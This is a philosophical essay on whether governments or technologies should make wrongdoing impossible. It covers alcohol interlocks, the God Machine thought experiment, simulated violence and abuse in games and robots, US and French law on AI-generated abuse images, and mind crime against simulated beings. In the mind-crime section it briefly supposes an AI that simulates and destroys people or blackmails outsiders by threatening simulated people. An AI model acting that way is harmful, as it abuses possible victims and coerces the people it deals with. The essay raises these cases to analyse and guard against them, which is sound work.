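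The number of trips explains the caution, since NHTSA estimates that Americans make about 227 billion a year. The carmakers' trade association has asked regulators to consider a false-alarm rate of one trip in 10,000. If every car had such a device, that rate would wrongly stop about 62,000 trips a day. Even if the device prevented all of the 10,000 or so deaths a year, there would be a little over 2,000 mistaken refusals for each life saved. Two thousand missed trips are a serious nuisance, but hardly anyone would let a person die to avoid them. Jailing 2,000 innocent people to save one life would be much harder to justify, so a government may fairly accept far more false alarms from a device that blocks an act than from one that leads to detention.

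Rich assumed a sensor that measures what the law forbids, which is a certain level of alcohol. But Congress also lets manufacturers use systems that measure only signs of impairment, such as a camera that tracks the driver's eyes or software that detects swerving. Thomas Massie, the congressman who tried to remove the funding, gives the example of a mother who swerves in a snowstorm to avoid a neighbour's pet and whose car then shuts down. He is right that such a system could stop people who have broken no law, though no rule requires cars to shut down in that situation, and NHTSA has warned of the dangers of stopping a car in a traffic lane.

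His supporters also call the device a government "kill switch", which is misleading. *Car 'Kill Switches' Aren't Coming In 2027* (Hughes, 2026) stresses that officials won't be able to turn off anyone's car remotely. The car's own software would make the decision. But the statute does not specify who may keep or see the data.

Engineers who struggle to prevent drunk driving will find murder much harder to prevent. Rich calls drunk driving "low hanging fruit" because legislators define it essentially by a measurement. Nobody can define murder that way. A device that stopped people from stirring powder into a neighbour's tea, for example, would mostly block people who were adding sugar. To stop only poisoners, a governing system would often need to know what people intend, and a system that could read intentions might also be able to change them.

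### The God Machine

Savulescu and Persson (2012), in *Moral Enhancement, Freedom and the God Machine*, imagine a computer that monitors the mental states of every human being and can alter them within nanoseconds without anyone noticing. When someone is about to commit murder, rape or torture, the machine makes him change his mind or forget the idea. It ignores petty theft and tax evasion, because Savulescu and Persson regard interference with people's freedom as bad in itself and justified only when it prevents a greater evil. Under this machine, the man who bought poison would reach for his neighbour's cup and find that he no longer meant to poison it.

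Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, don't expect anyone to build the God Machine. They discuss it to find out whether anything can justify the horror most people feel at the idea. Their practical proposal is moral bioenhancement, which means using drugs or other biomedical means to strengthen motives such as sympathy. They had argued for it in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011) on the ground that people can now wipe out life on Earth and that moral education probably won't improve them enough to prevent this. The God Machine, by contrast, would leave a cruel man's motives alone and remove only his decision to act on them.

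Deleting an intention may be harder than it sounds. *Objections to the God Machine Thought Experiment* questions whether the idea of the machine makes sense, because beliefs, desires and intentions depend on one another. After the machine deletes the poisoner's intention, he still hates his neighbour and still believes that the poison would kill him. If that hatred and belief led him to a decision once, they may do so again a minute later. The machine would then have to keep deleting the decision or start changing the hatred and the belief too, and the more it changed, the less free it could leave him in other respects.

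### People who would have done right anyway

Most people never come close to committing murder, so the machine would never intervene in their minds. Persson and Savulescu argue that these people would act just as freely as they do now.

The argument comes from the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who in 1969 argued against the principle that people are responsible for what they do only if they could have done otherwise. In his best-known case, Black wants Jones to do something and can make him do it, but will step in only if Jones is about to decide against it. Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, so Black never steps in. Jones couldn't have done otherwise, yet he seems fully responsible, since Black played no part in what happened.

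Persson and Savulescu imagine a mechanism in your brain that would force you to decide rightly if you were about to decide wrongly. If you weigh the reasons and decide rightly by yourself, the mechanism stays idle. They think you then deserve as much praise as someone without the mechanism, because praise depends on how you actually reached the decision.

John Harris, the bioethicist and their most persistent critic, compares this to sitting in a room that you don't know is locked. You may be content to stay, but you aren't free to leave. They agree, but reply that you still stay freely. John Locke discussed almost the same case in the seventeenth century and concluded that the man stays willingly but is not at liberty to go. Both sides can accept Locke's description, but they disagree about whether freedom requires having an alternative or only doing what you choose.

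Harris also accuses them of giving up the principle that "ought" implies "can", which holds that people have a duty to do something only if they can do it. They answer that someone who ought to stay in the locked room can stay, even though he can't leave. Likewise, someone who ought not to kill can refrain from killing, even if a machine would have stopped him if he had tried to kill. This answer seems right.

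The locked room is a better comparison while nobody knows about the lock. Persson and Savulescu stress that a hidden lock doesn't affect how you deliberate. But they also suggest that an elected assembly could review the God Machine, and then everybody would know about it. A man who knows that a door is locked may still stay because he likes the company, but he can't seriously consider leaving. Similarly, someone who knew about the machine would have no need to resist a temptation to kill, since the machine would stop him anyway.

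Public knowledge of the machine also creates a problem about praise. *Objections to the God Machine Thought Experiment* doubts that people under the machine could justifiably praise themselves or others for not committing terrible acts. If a man puts down the poison, neither he nor his neighbour can tell whether his conscience or the computer stopped him. Frankfurt's argument shows at most that he may deserve praise, not that anyone could know he does. For most people this would be a small loss, because they don't take pride in not committing murder. It would matter more to someone who had struggled with violent impulses for years and could never find out whether he had mastered them.

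### The freedom to fall

The machine removes what Harris calls the "freedom to fall", after John Milton's description of Adam and Eve in *Paradise Lost*. In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010), he argued that the only reliable ways to make people better were upbringing, education and improvements to their general powers of thought. In *Moral Blindness* (2016), a later reply to Persson and Savulescu, he asks whether anything could count as moral enhancement if it stopped people from choosing for themselves to try to be good.

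In *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle*, Jonathan Pugh finds that Harris sometimes seems to mean the freedom to *do* wrong and sometimes the freedom to *choose* to do it. The difference matters for prevention. A drunk man whose car won't start has still chosen to drive, whereas the God Machine would have taken the choice away. If Harris mainly wants to protect choice, he can accept a car that won't start for a drunk driver and a system that knocks the cup from every poisoner's hand. Obstruction of this sort would keep the neighbour as safe as removing the choice would, though Pugh notes that it wouldn't count as moral enhancement under Thomas Douglas's definition, because the wrongdoer's motives may be as bad as ever.

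Anyone who cares about both the victim and the offender's choice should therefore prefer obstruction wherever it works. A right of mental integrity also supports obstruction, which doesn't interfere with the mind. The best case for the God Machine covers only grave wrongs that nothing milder can stop, such as the release of a pathogen by a virologist who works alone at home.

In those cases, we have to weigh the freedom to fall against the victims' lives. The philosopher Michael Hauskeller discusses this conflict as the "Little Alex" problem, after the narrator of Anthony Burgess's novel *A Clockwork Orange*. Alex is a teenage gang leader who rapes and kills. The state gives him a drug that makes him ill while he watches violent films, until even the thought of violence sickens him. The prison chaplain objects that Alex no longer has a choice. Hauskeller admits that it is hard to see how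 a world without evil deeds could be worse than one in which people are free to commit them and do. But he defends the paradoxical view that being able to do undesirable things can be desirable.

Readers recoil from Alex's treatment partly because it is agonising, leaves him unable to defend himself and spoils the music he loves, none of which is true of the God Machine. The remaining objection is that Alex behaves well for no reason of his own. That is a loss to Alex, but it is hard to see why someone else should be attacked to spare him that loss.

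*The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, a review of the debate, quotes Savulescu and Persson's claim in their original article that any loss of freedom would be "outweighed by the fact that there are no victims". The review also cites the philosopher David DeGrazia, who warns against exaggerating the value of freedom because it matters that people behave well, even if they do so less freely.

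Harris objects that under the machine nobody could learn from moral mistakes. Persson and Savulescu reply that people could still learn from lesser ones, such as petty theft, and that some lessons are not worth the harm they require. They quote Ivan Karamazov, who in Dostoevsky's novel tells his brother about a couple who tortured their small daughter. Ivan asks why anyone should have to know good and evil "when it costs so much".

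Their reply is convincing for murder and torture. Even someone who valued only freedom would have to count the victim's freedom too, and a murderer who exercises his freedom to fall takes away every choice his victim would have made. The reply is weaker for smaller wrongs. A shoplifter's victim loses some stock, and a government that rewrote the shoplifter's mind to prevent that loss would do more harm than the theft.

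### Whether there is a right to do wrong

A person's rights sometimes forbid others to interfere even when interfering would do more good than harm. In a 1981 article, *A Right to Do Wrong*, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues that some of these rights protect immoral acts. One of his examples is a man who wins a lottery, spends all the money on racehorses and champagne, and refuses to give any to a desperately deserving charity. Another is someone who campaigns and votes for a racist party. Others may condemn these people and argue with them, but may not stop them.

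Waldron's reason is that rights protect the choices that shape a person's life, including those about money, politics and friendship, and people can go badly wrong in these choices. If a right ended wherever someone chose badly, it would protect little except trivial decisions. He claims only that others shouldn't interfere. The lottery winner's right to spend the money doesn't give him any reason to spend it on champagne.

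None of this supports a right to commit murder. A poisoner who kills his neighbour violates the neighbour's right to life, whereas the charity had no right to the winnings. Persson and Savulescu deny that any right to autonomy extends to atrocious acts. Someone who believes strongly in the right to do wrong could therefore let a government make murder impossible, though he might object to its methods.

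The God Machine permits petty theft, but Waldron's argument wouldn't protect it, because a purse belongs to its owner. The machine leaves the thief alone only because altering his mind would be worse than letting him steal the purse. That reason weakens as the methods of prevention become gentler. If a government could make purses impossible to steal without touching anybody's mind or watching anybody's movements, the thief would have no complaint. But the lottery winner would still have a complaint against a device that made him give to charity, even a painless and perfectly accurate one, because it would override a choice that was his to make.

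### A community of people who could do wrong

The legal scholar Roger Brownsword worries about how making wrongdoing impossible affects everyone, not just offenders. He argues that members of a moral community try to do the right thing because it is right, and that this means little unless they could also do the wrong thing. Drivers can choose whether to obey a law against speeding, but they lose that choice if an engineer limits how fast their cars can go.

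Brownsword's worry applies to obstruction as well as to the God Machine. Philosophers generally think that people can't intend to do what they believe to be impossible. A rational man who knows that poison will never reach his neighbour's lips can't decide to poison him, though he can still hate him and wish him dead. So a government that blocked every murder, and let people know it, would remove murderous intentions without altering anyone's mind. Only people who didn't know about the obstruction, or thought they could beat it, would still have the choice that it seemed to leave intact.

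A moral community probably does not need its members to be able to murder, though. In a town where nobody could kill, people could still lie to their friends, neglect their parents and cheat their customers, so they would have many chances to choose well or badly. Brownsword himself accepts in later work that governments may use technology to protect the basic conditions any community depends on, and its members' survival is surely one of them.

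Rich's argument gets stronger as such devices accumulate. A sensor that stops drunk drivers, or one that stopped speeding, would hardly change moral life. But Rich fears that people who are used to the first device will examine the next less carefully, until governments are blocking offences that have nothing to do with cars. Each device might be reasonable on its own, but people living under all of them would have far fewer chances to do right by choice, even though they would also do much less wrong.

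### An idle machine

In *Better living through chemistry*, Robert Sparrow argues that the God Machine could leave people unfree even if it never interfered with them and would do so only if they chose to do wrong. He draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit's idea that freedom is the absence of domination, and that a person is dominated when someone else has the power to interfere with them at will. A slave with an indulgent master may do as he likes all his life and still not be free. Sparrow accepts that moral enhancement might still be justified in theory, but he thinks people are much more likely to use such technology for ill than for good.

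Persson and Savulescu can be partly right about the God Machine, and so can Sparrow. A woman who would never hurt anyone may act freely all her life, as Persson and Savulescu maintain, even though someone else has the power to rewrite her mind. How much this should trouble her depends on who holds that power and what limits them. Whoever controls the God Machine could do almost anything to her, while the carmaker's software can only keep her from driving, and no official can operate it remotely.

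Harris compares accepting the machine to selling or giving yourself into slavery. Persson and Savulescu answer that laws restrict people too, and that nobody calls the citizens of a decent state slaves. They propose an elected assembly that could add borderline acts to the list of what the machine prevents, or remove them. But some acts, such as killing or torturing innocent people who haven't consented, could never be removed, and others could never be added. If members of the assembly were about to decide to override these limits, the machine would stop them. Persson and Savulescu defend this by pointing out that democracy is fallible, as Hitler's rise to power showed.

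This safeguard strengthens Sparrow's objection. The assembly couldn't correct a mistake in the permanent part of the list, because the machine would keep its members from deciding to. The people who first wrote that part would have to get it right, and an absolute rule can be wrong even when it looks beyond dispute. In July 1944 Claus von Stauffenberg left a bomb under the table at one of Hitler's conferences. Hitler survived, but the bomb killed a stenographer and three officers. A machine that prevented every killing of an innocent person would probably have stopped Stauffenberg because of the stenographer, and no assembly could have made an exception.

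Rich warns that when a government removes an option without a public trial, people may not realise it is gone or know whom to blame. The danger is modest with a car, because a driver stuck in a car park knows that something has stopped him and can complain to the manufacturer, a court or a newspaper. Stauffenberg could not have protested, because he would have changed his mind without knowing that anything had stopped him.

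## Simulated wrongs without a victim

Even if a government made murder impossible, people would still describe murders in novels and commit them in video games. The government couldn't treat these people as failed murderers, because they aren't trying to kill anyone. To justify stopping them, it would have to object to the pretence itself, which has no victim (leaving aside simulated people who might feel).

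There are at least four possible objections. A book or game might make real wrongs more likely, for example by making poisoning look easy. It might corrupt the person who enjoys it, even if he never hurts anyone. It might insult or endanger a group of real people, as a game that gave points for shooting refugees would. Or pretending to do something terrible might be wrong in itself, whatever its effects.

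Each objection would support a different law. If the worry is real poisonings, the government needs evidence that the game leads to them. If the worry is insult, public sale matters much more than a copy in a locked drawer, which can't insult people who don't know it exists. The corruption could happen just as easily in private. Someone who thinks the pretence is wrong in itself doesn't need evidence about consequences, but must still explain why the government should step in, since Waldron's lottery winner shows that people have a right to do some things that are wrong.

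### Whether simulated violence causes real violence

Psychologists who study violent video games usually measure aggression, such as hitting or fighting, because murder is too rare to show up in their samples. In 2018 Anna Prescott, James Sargent and Jay Hull pooled 24 studies that had followed more than 17,000 young people for three months to four years. Those who played more violent games were slightly more aggressive later, even after accounting for their initial aggression. The standardised effect was about 0.11, falling to about 0.08 after also accounting for other differences the studies had recorded. For a player well above average in violent gaming, the smaller effect is comparable to a difference of about half a centimetre in men's height.

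Aaron Drummond, James Sauer and Christopher Ferguson pooled 28 samples in 2020, covering about 21,000 young people, and found a correlation of 0.059 between playing violent games and aggression. That would account for about a third of one per cent of the variation in aggression. In the studies that used the most good research practices, the correlation was 0.012, which they couldn't distinguish from zero. The two teams disagree about whether the games have any effect at all. Aggressive children may prefer violent games, and a study that only observes what people choose to play can't fully rule out that explanation for the correlation.

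An experiment can, because the researchers decide who plays what. In one that Simone Kühn and colleagues reported in 2018, 77 adults played the violent *Grand Theft Auto V* every day for two months, played the peaceful *The Sims 3*, or played nothing. The researchers detected no effect of the violent game on aggression. But with about 25 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed an effect as small as the one Prescott's team found.

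The economists Gordon Dahl and Stefano DellaVigna compared violent crime on American weekends when violent films drew large and small audiences. They reported in 2009 that for each extra million viewers, violent crime was 1.1 to 1.3 per cent lower that evening, probably because young men who might have been drinking and fighting were in a cinema. This shows that a ban on violent films could backfire by sending the audience to places where they are more likely to drink and fight, though it doesn't show that the films improve anyone.

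These studies give a government little reason to ban violent games and films for everyone. They do not rule out that some game might push an unusual person towards murder. But to prevent this, officials would have to pick that person out from millions of other players, and they would have the same problem with false positives as the detector of future killers.

### The gamer's dilemma

Most people who play violent games think they are doing nothing wrong, yet would be appalled by a game in which the player abused a child. In *The gamer's dilemma*, Morgan Luck (2009) asked whether anything justifies judging the two kinds of game differently.

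1. Murdering a character in a game is permissible because it harms no real person.
2. Abusing a child character in a game harms no real person either.
3. So, unless the two differ in some other way that matters morally, the abuse is permissible too.

A player who can't find such a difference must either accept both acts or reject both, and rejecting both would mean giving up a large share of existing games.

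Luck considers several possible reasons for treating games about murder differently from games about abuse. One is that society accepts the first but not the second. That is true, but societies have accepted many things that were wrong. Another is that playing at abuse makes real abuse more likely. This claim would need evidence, and the same reasoning would count against simulated murder if violent games made players violent.

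A more promising difference is what players enjoy. Someone who shoots a guard in a game usually wants to get past him, whereas someone who chose to simulate abuse would probably want the abuse for its own sake. This explains why people distrust the second player, but the difference depends on the game and the player. Some players enjoy the killing, and a designer could make the abuse only a step towards winning, in a game most people would still object to.

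Other philosophers have looked for the difference in the images. IEET's *The Gamer's Dilemma* describes Christopher Bartel's proposal that virtual child abuse, unlike virtual murder, is an instance of child pornography. But the most obvious reason to condemn child pornography is the harm to a real child, and the virtual kind involves no real child. Bartel therefore relies on Neil Levy's argument that these images make inequality erotic, which damages the standing of women. That objection would also apply to much lawful pornography featuring adults, so it doesn't explain why people find the abuse of children so much worse.

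Stephanie Patridge's answer seems better to me than Bartel's only if it can be put without the word "pornography", and it can.

She argues that some images carry a social meaning that a decent person can't dismiss, because of what has happened to real people. A player who enjoys a game about lynching and says it's only pixels has failed to understand something about his neighbours. On this account, a game about murder may be as bad as a game about abuse if it recalls the murder of a particular group. The anonymous guards in most shooting games don't recall any real people. The account also explains why public display matters.

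Some writers reject one of the two intuitions instead. Ali (2015), in *A new solution to the gamer's dilemma*, argues that some virtual murders are wrong and some virtual abuse is permissible, depending on the context in which the game presents the act. A game could depict abuse to help players understand a victim, as a serious novel might. *Is It Distinctively Wrong to Simulate Doing Wrong?* argues that virtual murder is wrong too, and its argument doesn't depend on any damage to the player's character or behaviour. The essay distinguishes simulating a wrong from representing one in other ways, so its argument need not imply that the novelist does wrong. But an actor who stabs Duncan in *Macbeth* also simulates a murder, and few people think he does anything wrong.

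In *Resisting the Gamer's Dilemma*, Montefiore and Formosa (2022) accept that existing answers to the dilemma deal with some pairs of cases but not all. They suggest that the remaining reaction may not be a moral one. People can recoil from something because it breaks a taboo or disgusts them, without having a moral reason to condemn it. If so, there may be no moral difference to find, and a government that banned the game would be enforcing a taboo.

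The reaction is probably more than disgust. A mother who discovered that her babysitter played such a game would find another babysitter, and would think this prudent, not squeamish. But she would be acting on what the game suggests about him, and she could be right to distrust him even if he wronged nobody by playing it. Her reaction is therefore a better reason to keep him away from her children than to send him to prison.

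### Robots

In *Robotic Rape and Robotic Child Sexual Abuse* (2017), the legal scholar John Danaher asks whether the law should punish people who use robots to act out these crimes. He assumes that the robots feel nothing and that nobody else comes to harm. His argument has two premises. The moralistic premise is that the criminal law may properly regulate some conduct that is morally wrong but harms no one else. The wrongness premise is that acting out rape or child abuse on a robot is conduct of that kind.

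Danaher borrows the first premise from the philosopher Steven Wall, who holds that the state may sometimes criminalise actions that damage the character of the person who performs them, and from Duff, who holds that some public wrongs are fit for criminal law even when they hurt nobody else. For the second premise, Danaher argues that a person who performs the simulated act either wants the real thing or is disturbingly insensitive to what the act means. This is close to Patridge's point about images.

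Anyone who accepts Mill's harm principle will reject the first premise. Even someone who doesn't will want to know its limits, since it could also cover gloating over a rival's illness, which is bad for the character too. The second premise is difficult for a different reason. If the act is wrong because of the desire it expresses, a law against it comes close to punishing the desire, with the robot serving mainly as evidence. Danaher can answer that acting out a desire is a choice, and that repeated choices form habits, but this answer depends partly on facts about how the habit affects people.

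In 2014 the roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed that childlike robots might help some people avoid offending against real children, as methadone helps people stay off heroin. In a later article Danaher replied that researchers probably couldn't test this hypothesis properly, and that governments should therefore be very cautious about the robots. Caution is a reasonable default when a mistake could seriously harm a child. It also returns the argument to the risk of real abuse, which many people who reject legal moralism would accept as a reason for a ban.

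Danaher calls his case for criminalisation tentative and says his framework may lead readers to question it. In *Child sex dolls and robots*, Chatterjee finds that importing the dolls is an offence under British law but that the law is otherwise unclear, and argues for new offences based on harm.

### Private possession in American law

American courts have considered most of these objections in cases about sexual images. They treat material as obscene if it is sexual, patently offensive by community standards, and without serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. Governments may generally ban its sale. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), agents looking for evidence of illegal bookmaking found three reels of obscene film in a man's desk drawer, and Georgia convicted him merely for having them.

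Georgia argued that it could protect a person's mind from obscenity just as it could protect their body. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument as an attempt to control a person's thoughts. Georgia also argued that obscene films might lead to sexual violence. The Court saw little evidence for this, and compared banning possession of such films to banning chemistry books because a reader might use one to make spirits at home. It said the usual ways to prevent crime are education and punishing the people who commit it.

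That last reply gets stronger as a government gets more powerful. If the government can stop nearly every real assault, it has less need to take away films that might encourage one. The reply to the argument about corruption doesn't depend on the government's power, because a perfectly effective government would have no better claim to a person's private thoughts than a weak one.

In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), the Court let Ohio punish a man for keeping photographs of real minors at home, although his privacy was no weaker than Stanley's. The Court explained that Ohio was trying to protect the children in the photographs, not the viewer's mind. The photographs were a lasting record of the children's abuse, and punishing people who kept them might shrink the market that paid for more.

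In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the government defended the federal ban on simulated child pornography by arguing that abusers could use the images to seduce children, and that the images whetted the appetites of paedophiles, kept the market for real images alive, and made real images harder to identify in court. The Court rejected all four arguments. It thought the link to later abuse was too remote. It found the market argument implausible because producers who could sell computer images would have little reason to risk prison by abusing a child. It also held that the government may not suppress lawful speech to suppress unlawful speech.

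### Images made by AI

In 2003 Congress passed a narrower law, which covers only obscene images but applies even if the minor in the picture doesn't exist. Prosecutors used it against Steven Anderegg, a software engineer accused of generating such images on his laptop and sending some to a boy on Instagram. They charged him with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images, and with transferring them to a minor, but conceded that the images showed no real child.

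In August 2026, the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit upheld the dismissal of the possession charge in *United States v. Steven Anderegg*. It held that *Stanley* protected what Anderegg kept at home, and that the government was repeating arguments the Supreme Court had rejected in 2002. The judges had misgivings about applying such an old decision to such different technology, but said that only the Supreme Court could change it.

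The 2002 decision left room for the government to prove a much stronger link between virtual images and real abuse. According to the Seventh Circuit, prosecutors offered no new proof, and the judges reviewed the research themselves and found it inconclusive. They cited a 2021 United States Sentencing Commission study, in which 43.9 per cent of people sentenced for possession had engaged in aggravating conduct before or during the offence. That figure comes from convicted offenders and has no comparison group, so it can't show that the images caused that conduct. In 2012 the commission reported that most research suggested viewing such images doesn't cause sex offences in the absence of other risk factors.

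Anderegg's victory is narrow. He still faces charges of production, distribution and transfer to a minor, and someone who generates an image on his own laptop produces and possesses it at the same moment. A right to possess the image gives him little protection if the government may punish him for producing it. Receiving images can also be a crime. In *United States v. Eddie Seaton*, another federal appeals court upheld a conviction for receiving obscene drawings, reasoning that the First Amendment doesn't protect obscenity whether the children are real or fictional.

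French law makes no exception for images kept at home. Clubic's *Une IA peut-elle créer des images pédocriminelles* reports that article 227-23 of the French penal code forbids making, distributing or possessing pornographic images of minors, including AI-generated images that involve no real person. A French prosecutor therefore doesn't need to show that a particular image harmed a child or made harm more likely.

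Two of the three judges in *Anderegg* wrote separately to ask the Supreme Court for guidance in a suitable case. They pointed out that fake images are now so realistic that investigators may waste time searching for children who don't exist, and that abusers may disguise real photographs as fakes. This is a serious practical argument for a ban, but it depends on investigators being unable to tell real images from fake ones, so it would not apply to a governing system that could reliably trace where an image came from.

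The two judges' other concern would remain even then. They suggested that demand for AI images might affect demand for images of real abuse, since developers can train their models on the real ones. Researchers have found hundreds of such images in a major dataset used to train image generators. If demand for AI images does have this effect, the trade in them has victims who don't appear in the pictures.

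## Simulations that may contain victims

Unlike an AI image, a detailed enough simulation could have a victim inside it. Suppose a man poisons a computer model of his neighbour. The real neighbour is unharmed and will never find out, and nothing outside the computer changes. If the model feels the poison, the man has tortured somebody, but if it feels nothing, he has done no more than someone playing a violent game.

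Bostrom introduced the term mind crime for this sort of harm in *Superintelligence* (2014), his book on what machines far more intelligent than people might do. Unlike other dangers of AI, it can occur without the machine affecting anything "outside its box", as a page on the discussion forum LessWrong points out. According to Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics What Duties Do We Owe a Sentient Digital Mind*, Nathan Rourke's 2025 book *Mind Crime* uses the term for any abuse or exploitation of digital minds, which would include overworking a conscious chatbot. Bostrom's narrower meaning is the one that raises a problem about privacy.

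### How a victim could get into a computer

*Nonperson Predicates*, a December 2008 essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes how a simulation could contain a person by accident. Astronomers discovered Neptune because Uranus wasn't quite where they calculated it should be. Their calculations used a simplified Uranus that behaved like the real one in the ways that mattered. Similarly, a machine built to predict people might do best with a simplified person. That model would have to match what people say when asked if they are conscious, and it might answer yes for much the same reasons they do. It could be a person without being a copy of anyone in particular.

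Good prediction also involves trying many hypotheses and dropping the ones that fail. If the hypotheses are people, Yudkowsky writes, they die when the machine disproves them, and there could be trillions of them. *Mindcrime*, an article on Arbital, a website about AI safety, adds that even a mundane task, such as working out what the instructions for a toaster oven mean, may require some model of the person who wrote them.

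Yudkowsky thinks that a powerful enough machine would probably create such people unless something disposed it not to. That depends on how much detail good prediction needs. Insurers predict deaths quite well without simulating anybody, and an efficient program might represent a range of possible people as a set of probabilities without simulating any particular one. Arbital replies that the remaining computation might still resemble a person closely enough to be conscious. That possibility is a reason not to rule the danger out, but it doesn't show that the danger is likely.

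A machine might model things other than people. Some part of a large program, even the part that allocates memory, might work best as a small agent with a model of itself, and might be conscious as a result. If it had nothing like pain, the only harm would be replacing it. A machine planning its own upgrades might also run and delete a great many conscious versions of itself.

The harm could also be deliberate. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, gives the example of an AI that simulates people to learn about human psychology and then quickly destroys them. An AI might blackmail someone outside the simulation by threatening the people in it, or create simulated people to make those outside unsure whether they are simulated too. A human sadist with a powerful enough computer could hurt simulated people for fun.

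The sadist deserves censure, but someone who runs a traffic forecast with no reason to suspect that it contains anyone does not. If the forecast does contain someone, a government may have grounds to stop the program but none to punish the person who ran it.

### The argument for stepping in

The case for letting a governing system interfere is short.

1. Harming a conscious being is harming somebody else.
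2. It makes no difference that this being exists inside one's own computer or one's own mind.
3. So the privacy of thought does not protect the harm.

The first premise is true only if the being really is somebody else. A man who lies awake reliving a humiliation makes a conscious being miserable, but only himself. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) uses acting to separate the cases. A contented digital actor may play a character in agony, as human actors do, but it may not do so by creating an inner character who suffers while the actor feels fine. If there is pain and the actor doesn't feel it, the pain must belong to someone else. This test is useful but hard to apply without already knowing who feels what.

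It is less clear that deleting such a being painlessly would harm it. Creating a being doesn't by itself give someone the right to end its existence, just as parents may not kill their children. The harm probably depends on the being, since one with plans for next year has more to lose than one as simple as a mouse. The case for intervention is clearest when the being suffers.

The second premise holds up well. Bostrom (2018), in *The Interests of Digital Minds*, imagines that you dislike your dog and let someone kick it. The kicker has not wronged you, but he has still harmed the dog. Owning a computer likewise doesn't excuse harming a being simulated on it. Bostrom and Shulman also propose a principle of substrate non-discrimination, under which two beings that function alike and have the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of. They allow for a possible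 exception based on Mary Anne Warren's view that relationships can raise a being's status, as they do for pets and babies. On that view, a simulated person whom nobody knows might have a weaker claim. Even then, it would be odd if a lack of relationships made it permissible to torture someone.

The victim's location does affect how much harm a rescue may do. Police who hear screams can break down a door, which can be replaced. If the victim is inside a mind, officials may be able to reach them only by reading or altering that mind. If the victim is inside an ordinary computer, an officer who pulls the plug may kill the person she came to save. She would have to pause the program and keep a copy until somebody had worked out what to do with it.

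The conclusion also assumes that privacy doesn't cover harm to others. Sher defends private thoughts on the ground that the people in them are only shadows, but this defence fails if one of them can feel. Mendlow's right of mental integrity doesn't forbid every rescue either, because officials who stop a simulated poisoning are protecting someone, as the police do when they throw the stun grenade. The argument for intervention is therefore fairly strong if the simulation contains someone who can feel.

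### Characters in heads and characters in computers

A novelist who writes about a poisoning seems to hurt nobody. Writers are often told to be cruel to their characters, and a commenter on Yudkowsky's essay wondered whether a character in an author's head might already be detailed enough to be a person. The commenter decided that characters probably are not that detailed.

One reason to agree is that a novelist imagines very little of a character. Writing that a man lay in pain until four in the morning does not produce hours of pain, or any pain at all. The man has no pulse between chapters, and there is no fact about what he ate for breakfast unless the novelist has thought about it. Bostrom and Shulman hold that any significant degree of consciousness requires a lot of computation, and a novelist's brain probably has little to spare for a second mind.

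The character's feelings also seem to be the novelist's own. She draws on her own capacity for grief to work out how he would grieve, and any tears are hers. Many authors report that their characters argue with them or refuse to follow the plot, but this may only show that some of an author's thinking is unconscious, as when a forgotten name suddenly comes back.

Neither reason helps the simulator much. His computer may calculate the neighbour's pulse and panic second by second, even when nobody is watching. If the computer has no feelings of its own, any panic must belong to the simulated neighbour.

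Even a very detailed simulation of a person may not be conscious. The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that simulating a mind doesn't produce one, just as simulating a storm doesn't make anything wet. But a simulated calculation is still a calculation, and the dispute is about whether consciousness is more like the storm or the calculation. Bostrom and Shulman think the right computation is enough, whatever material carries it out, so a sufficiently faithful emulation of a human brain would be conscious. They also think consciousness comes in degrees, in which case there may be no exact point at which a simulated person becomes a victim.

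### What researchers know about conscious machines

Scientists don't agree about what makes people conscious, let alone machines. In April 2025 the Cogitate Consortium, which included supporters of two leading theories, published a joint test of both in *Nature*. Global workspace theory holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely. Integrated information theory ties consciousness to how strongly the parts of a system affect one another. The group recorded the brain activity of 256 people as they looked at images, and the results contradicted some important predictions of each theory.

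The theories also disagree about whether computers could be conscious. A program could have a global workspace, but supporters of integrated information theory generally deny that any program could make an ordinary digital computer conscious.

What chatbots say about themselves is weak evidence, because developers train them on human writing, which is full of people describing their feelings. In October 2025 Jack Lindsey, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, tried to get around this problem by planting the pattern for a particular concept in language models' internal activity and asking whether they noticed anything. At the best setting, the most successful model detected and named the concept about a fifth of the time, so some of its reports depend on what is happening inside it. But a system can report on its own state without feeling anything, as a smoke alarm does when its battery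 is low, and Lindsey did not claim that the model felt anything.

In January 2026 the research organisation Rethink Priorities published an assessment that combined many theories of consciousness. Overall, the evidence counted against the language models of 2024 being conscious, but not decisively, and much more heavily against ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. A 1 per cent estimate of the chance that a particular simulation is conscious is therefore an educated guess.

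### A test that errs in one direction

Yudkowsky thinks that a government or a programmer could manage without a full theory of consciousness if they had what he calls a nonperson predicate, a test that returns 1 for every person and either 0 or 1 for everything else. A machine could run any model that gets a 0, because that result proves that no person is there. Like Rich's alcohol sensor, the test would block some harmless cases to catch the harmful ones, since some models that contain no person would also get a 1.

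A test that returned 1 for everything would meet the definition but be useless. Yudkowsky admits he has nothing better than trivial tests like this. The Arbital article explains why a useful one is hard to find. Even approving all simulations of gravity could be unsafe, because a large enough system of orbiting bodies could in principle work as a computer and run a person. Blocking the obvious ways of modelling people might not help either, because a machine that still had to predict them would use the next best method, which might well create a person of a kind the rule had missed. Nobody can test a program by running it to see whether anyone inside complains, since that would do the harm the test is meant to prevent.

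Yudkowsky fears that asking a clever machine to work out the answer would be circular, because predicting what people would conclude about consciousness after long reflection might involve simulating them as they reflect. Paul, a commenter on the article, replies that a machine needs only a basic understanding of someone to guess that they would object to a literal simulation of themselves. It could avoid the flagrant cases and ask people about the doubtful ones. Paul seems right about flagrant cases, which include most of what a sadist would want to do. Yudkowsky's worry remains in doubtful cases, because the people the machine asked wouldn't know the answer either.

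### Freedom of thought for a mind that can hold others

Bostrom and Shulman argue that freedom of thought would need adapting for AIs with superhuman powers. They compare this to campaign finance laws, which may limit how billionaires and corporations use their freedom of speech. An AI might be able to create conscious beings within its mind and abuse them. Protecting such beings might therefore require monitoring and restricting harms that occur entirely in the AI's private thought.

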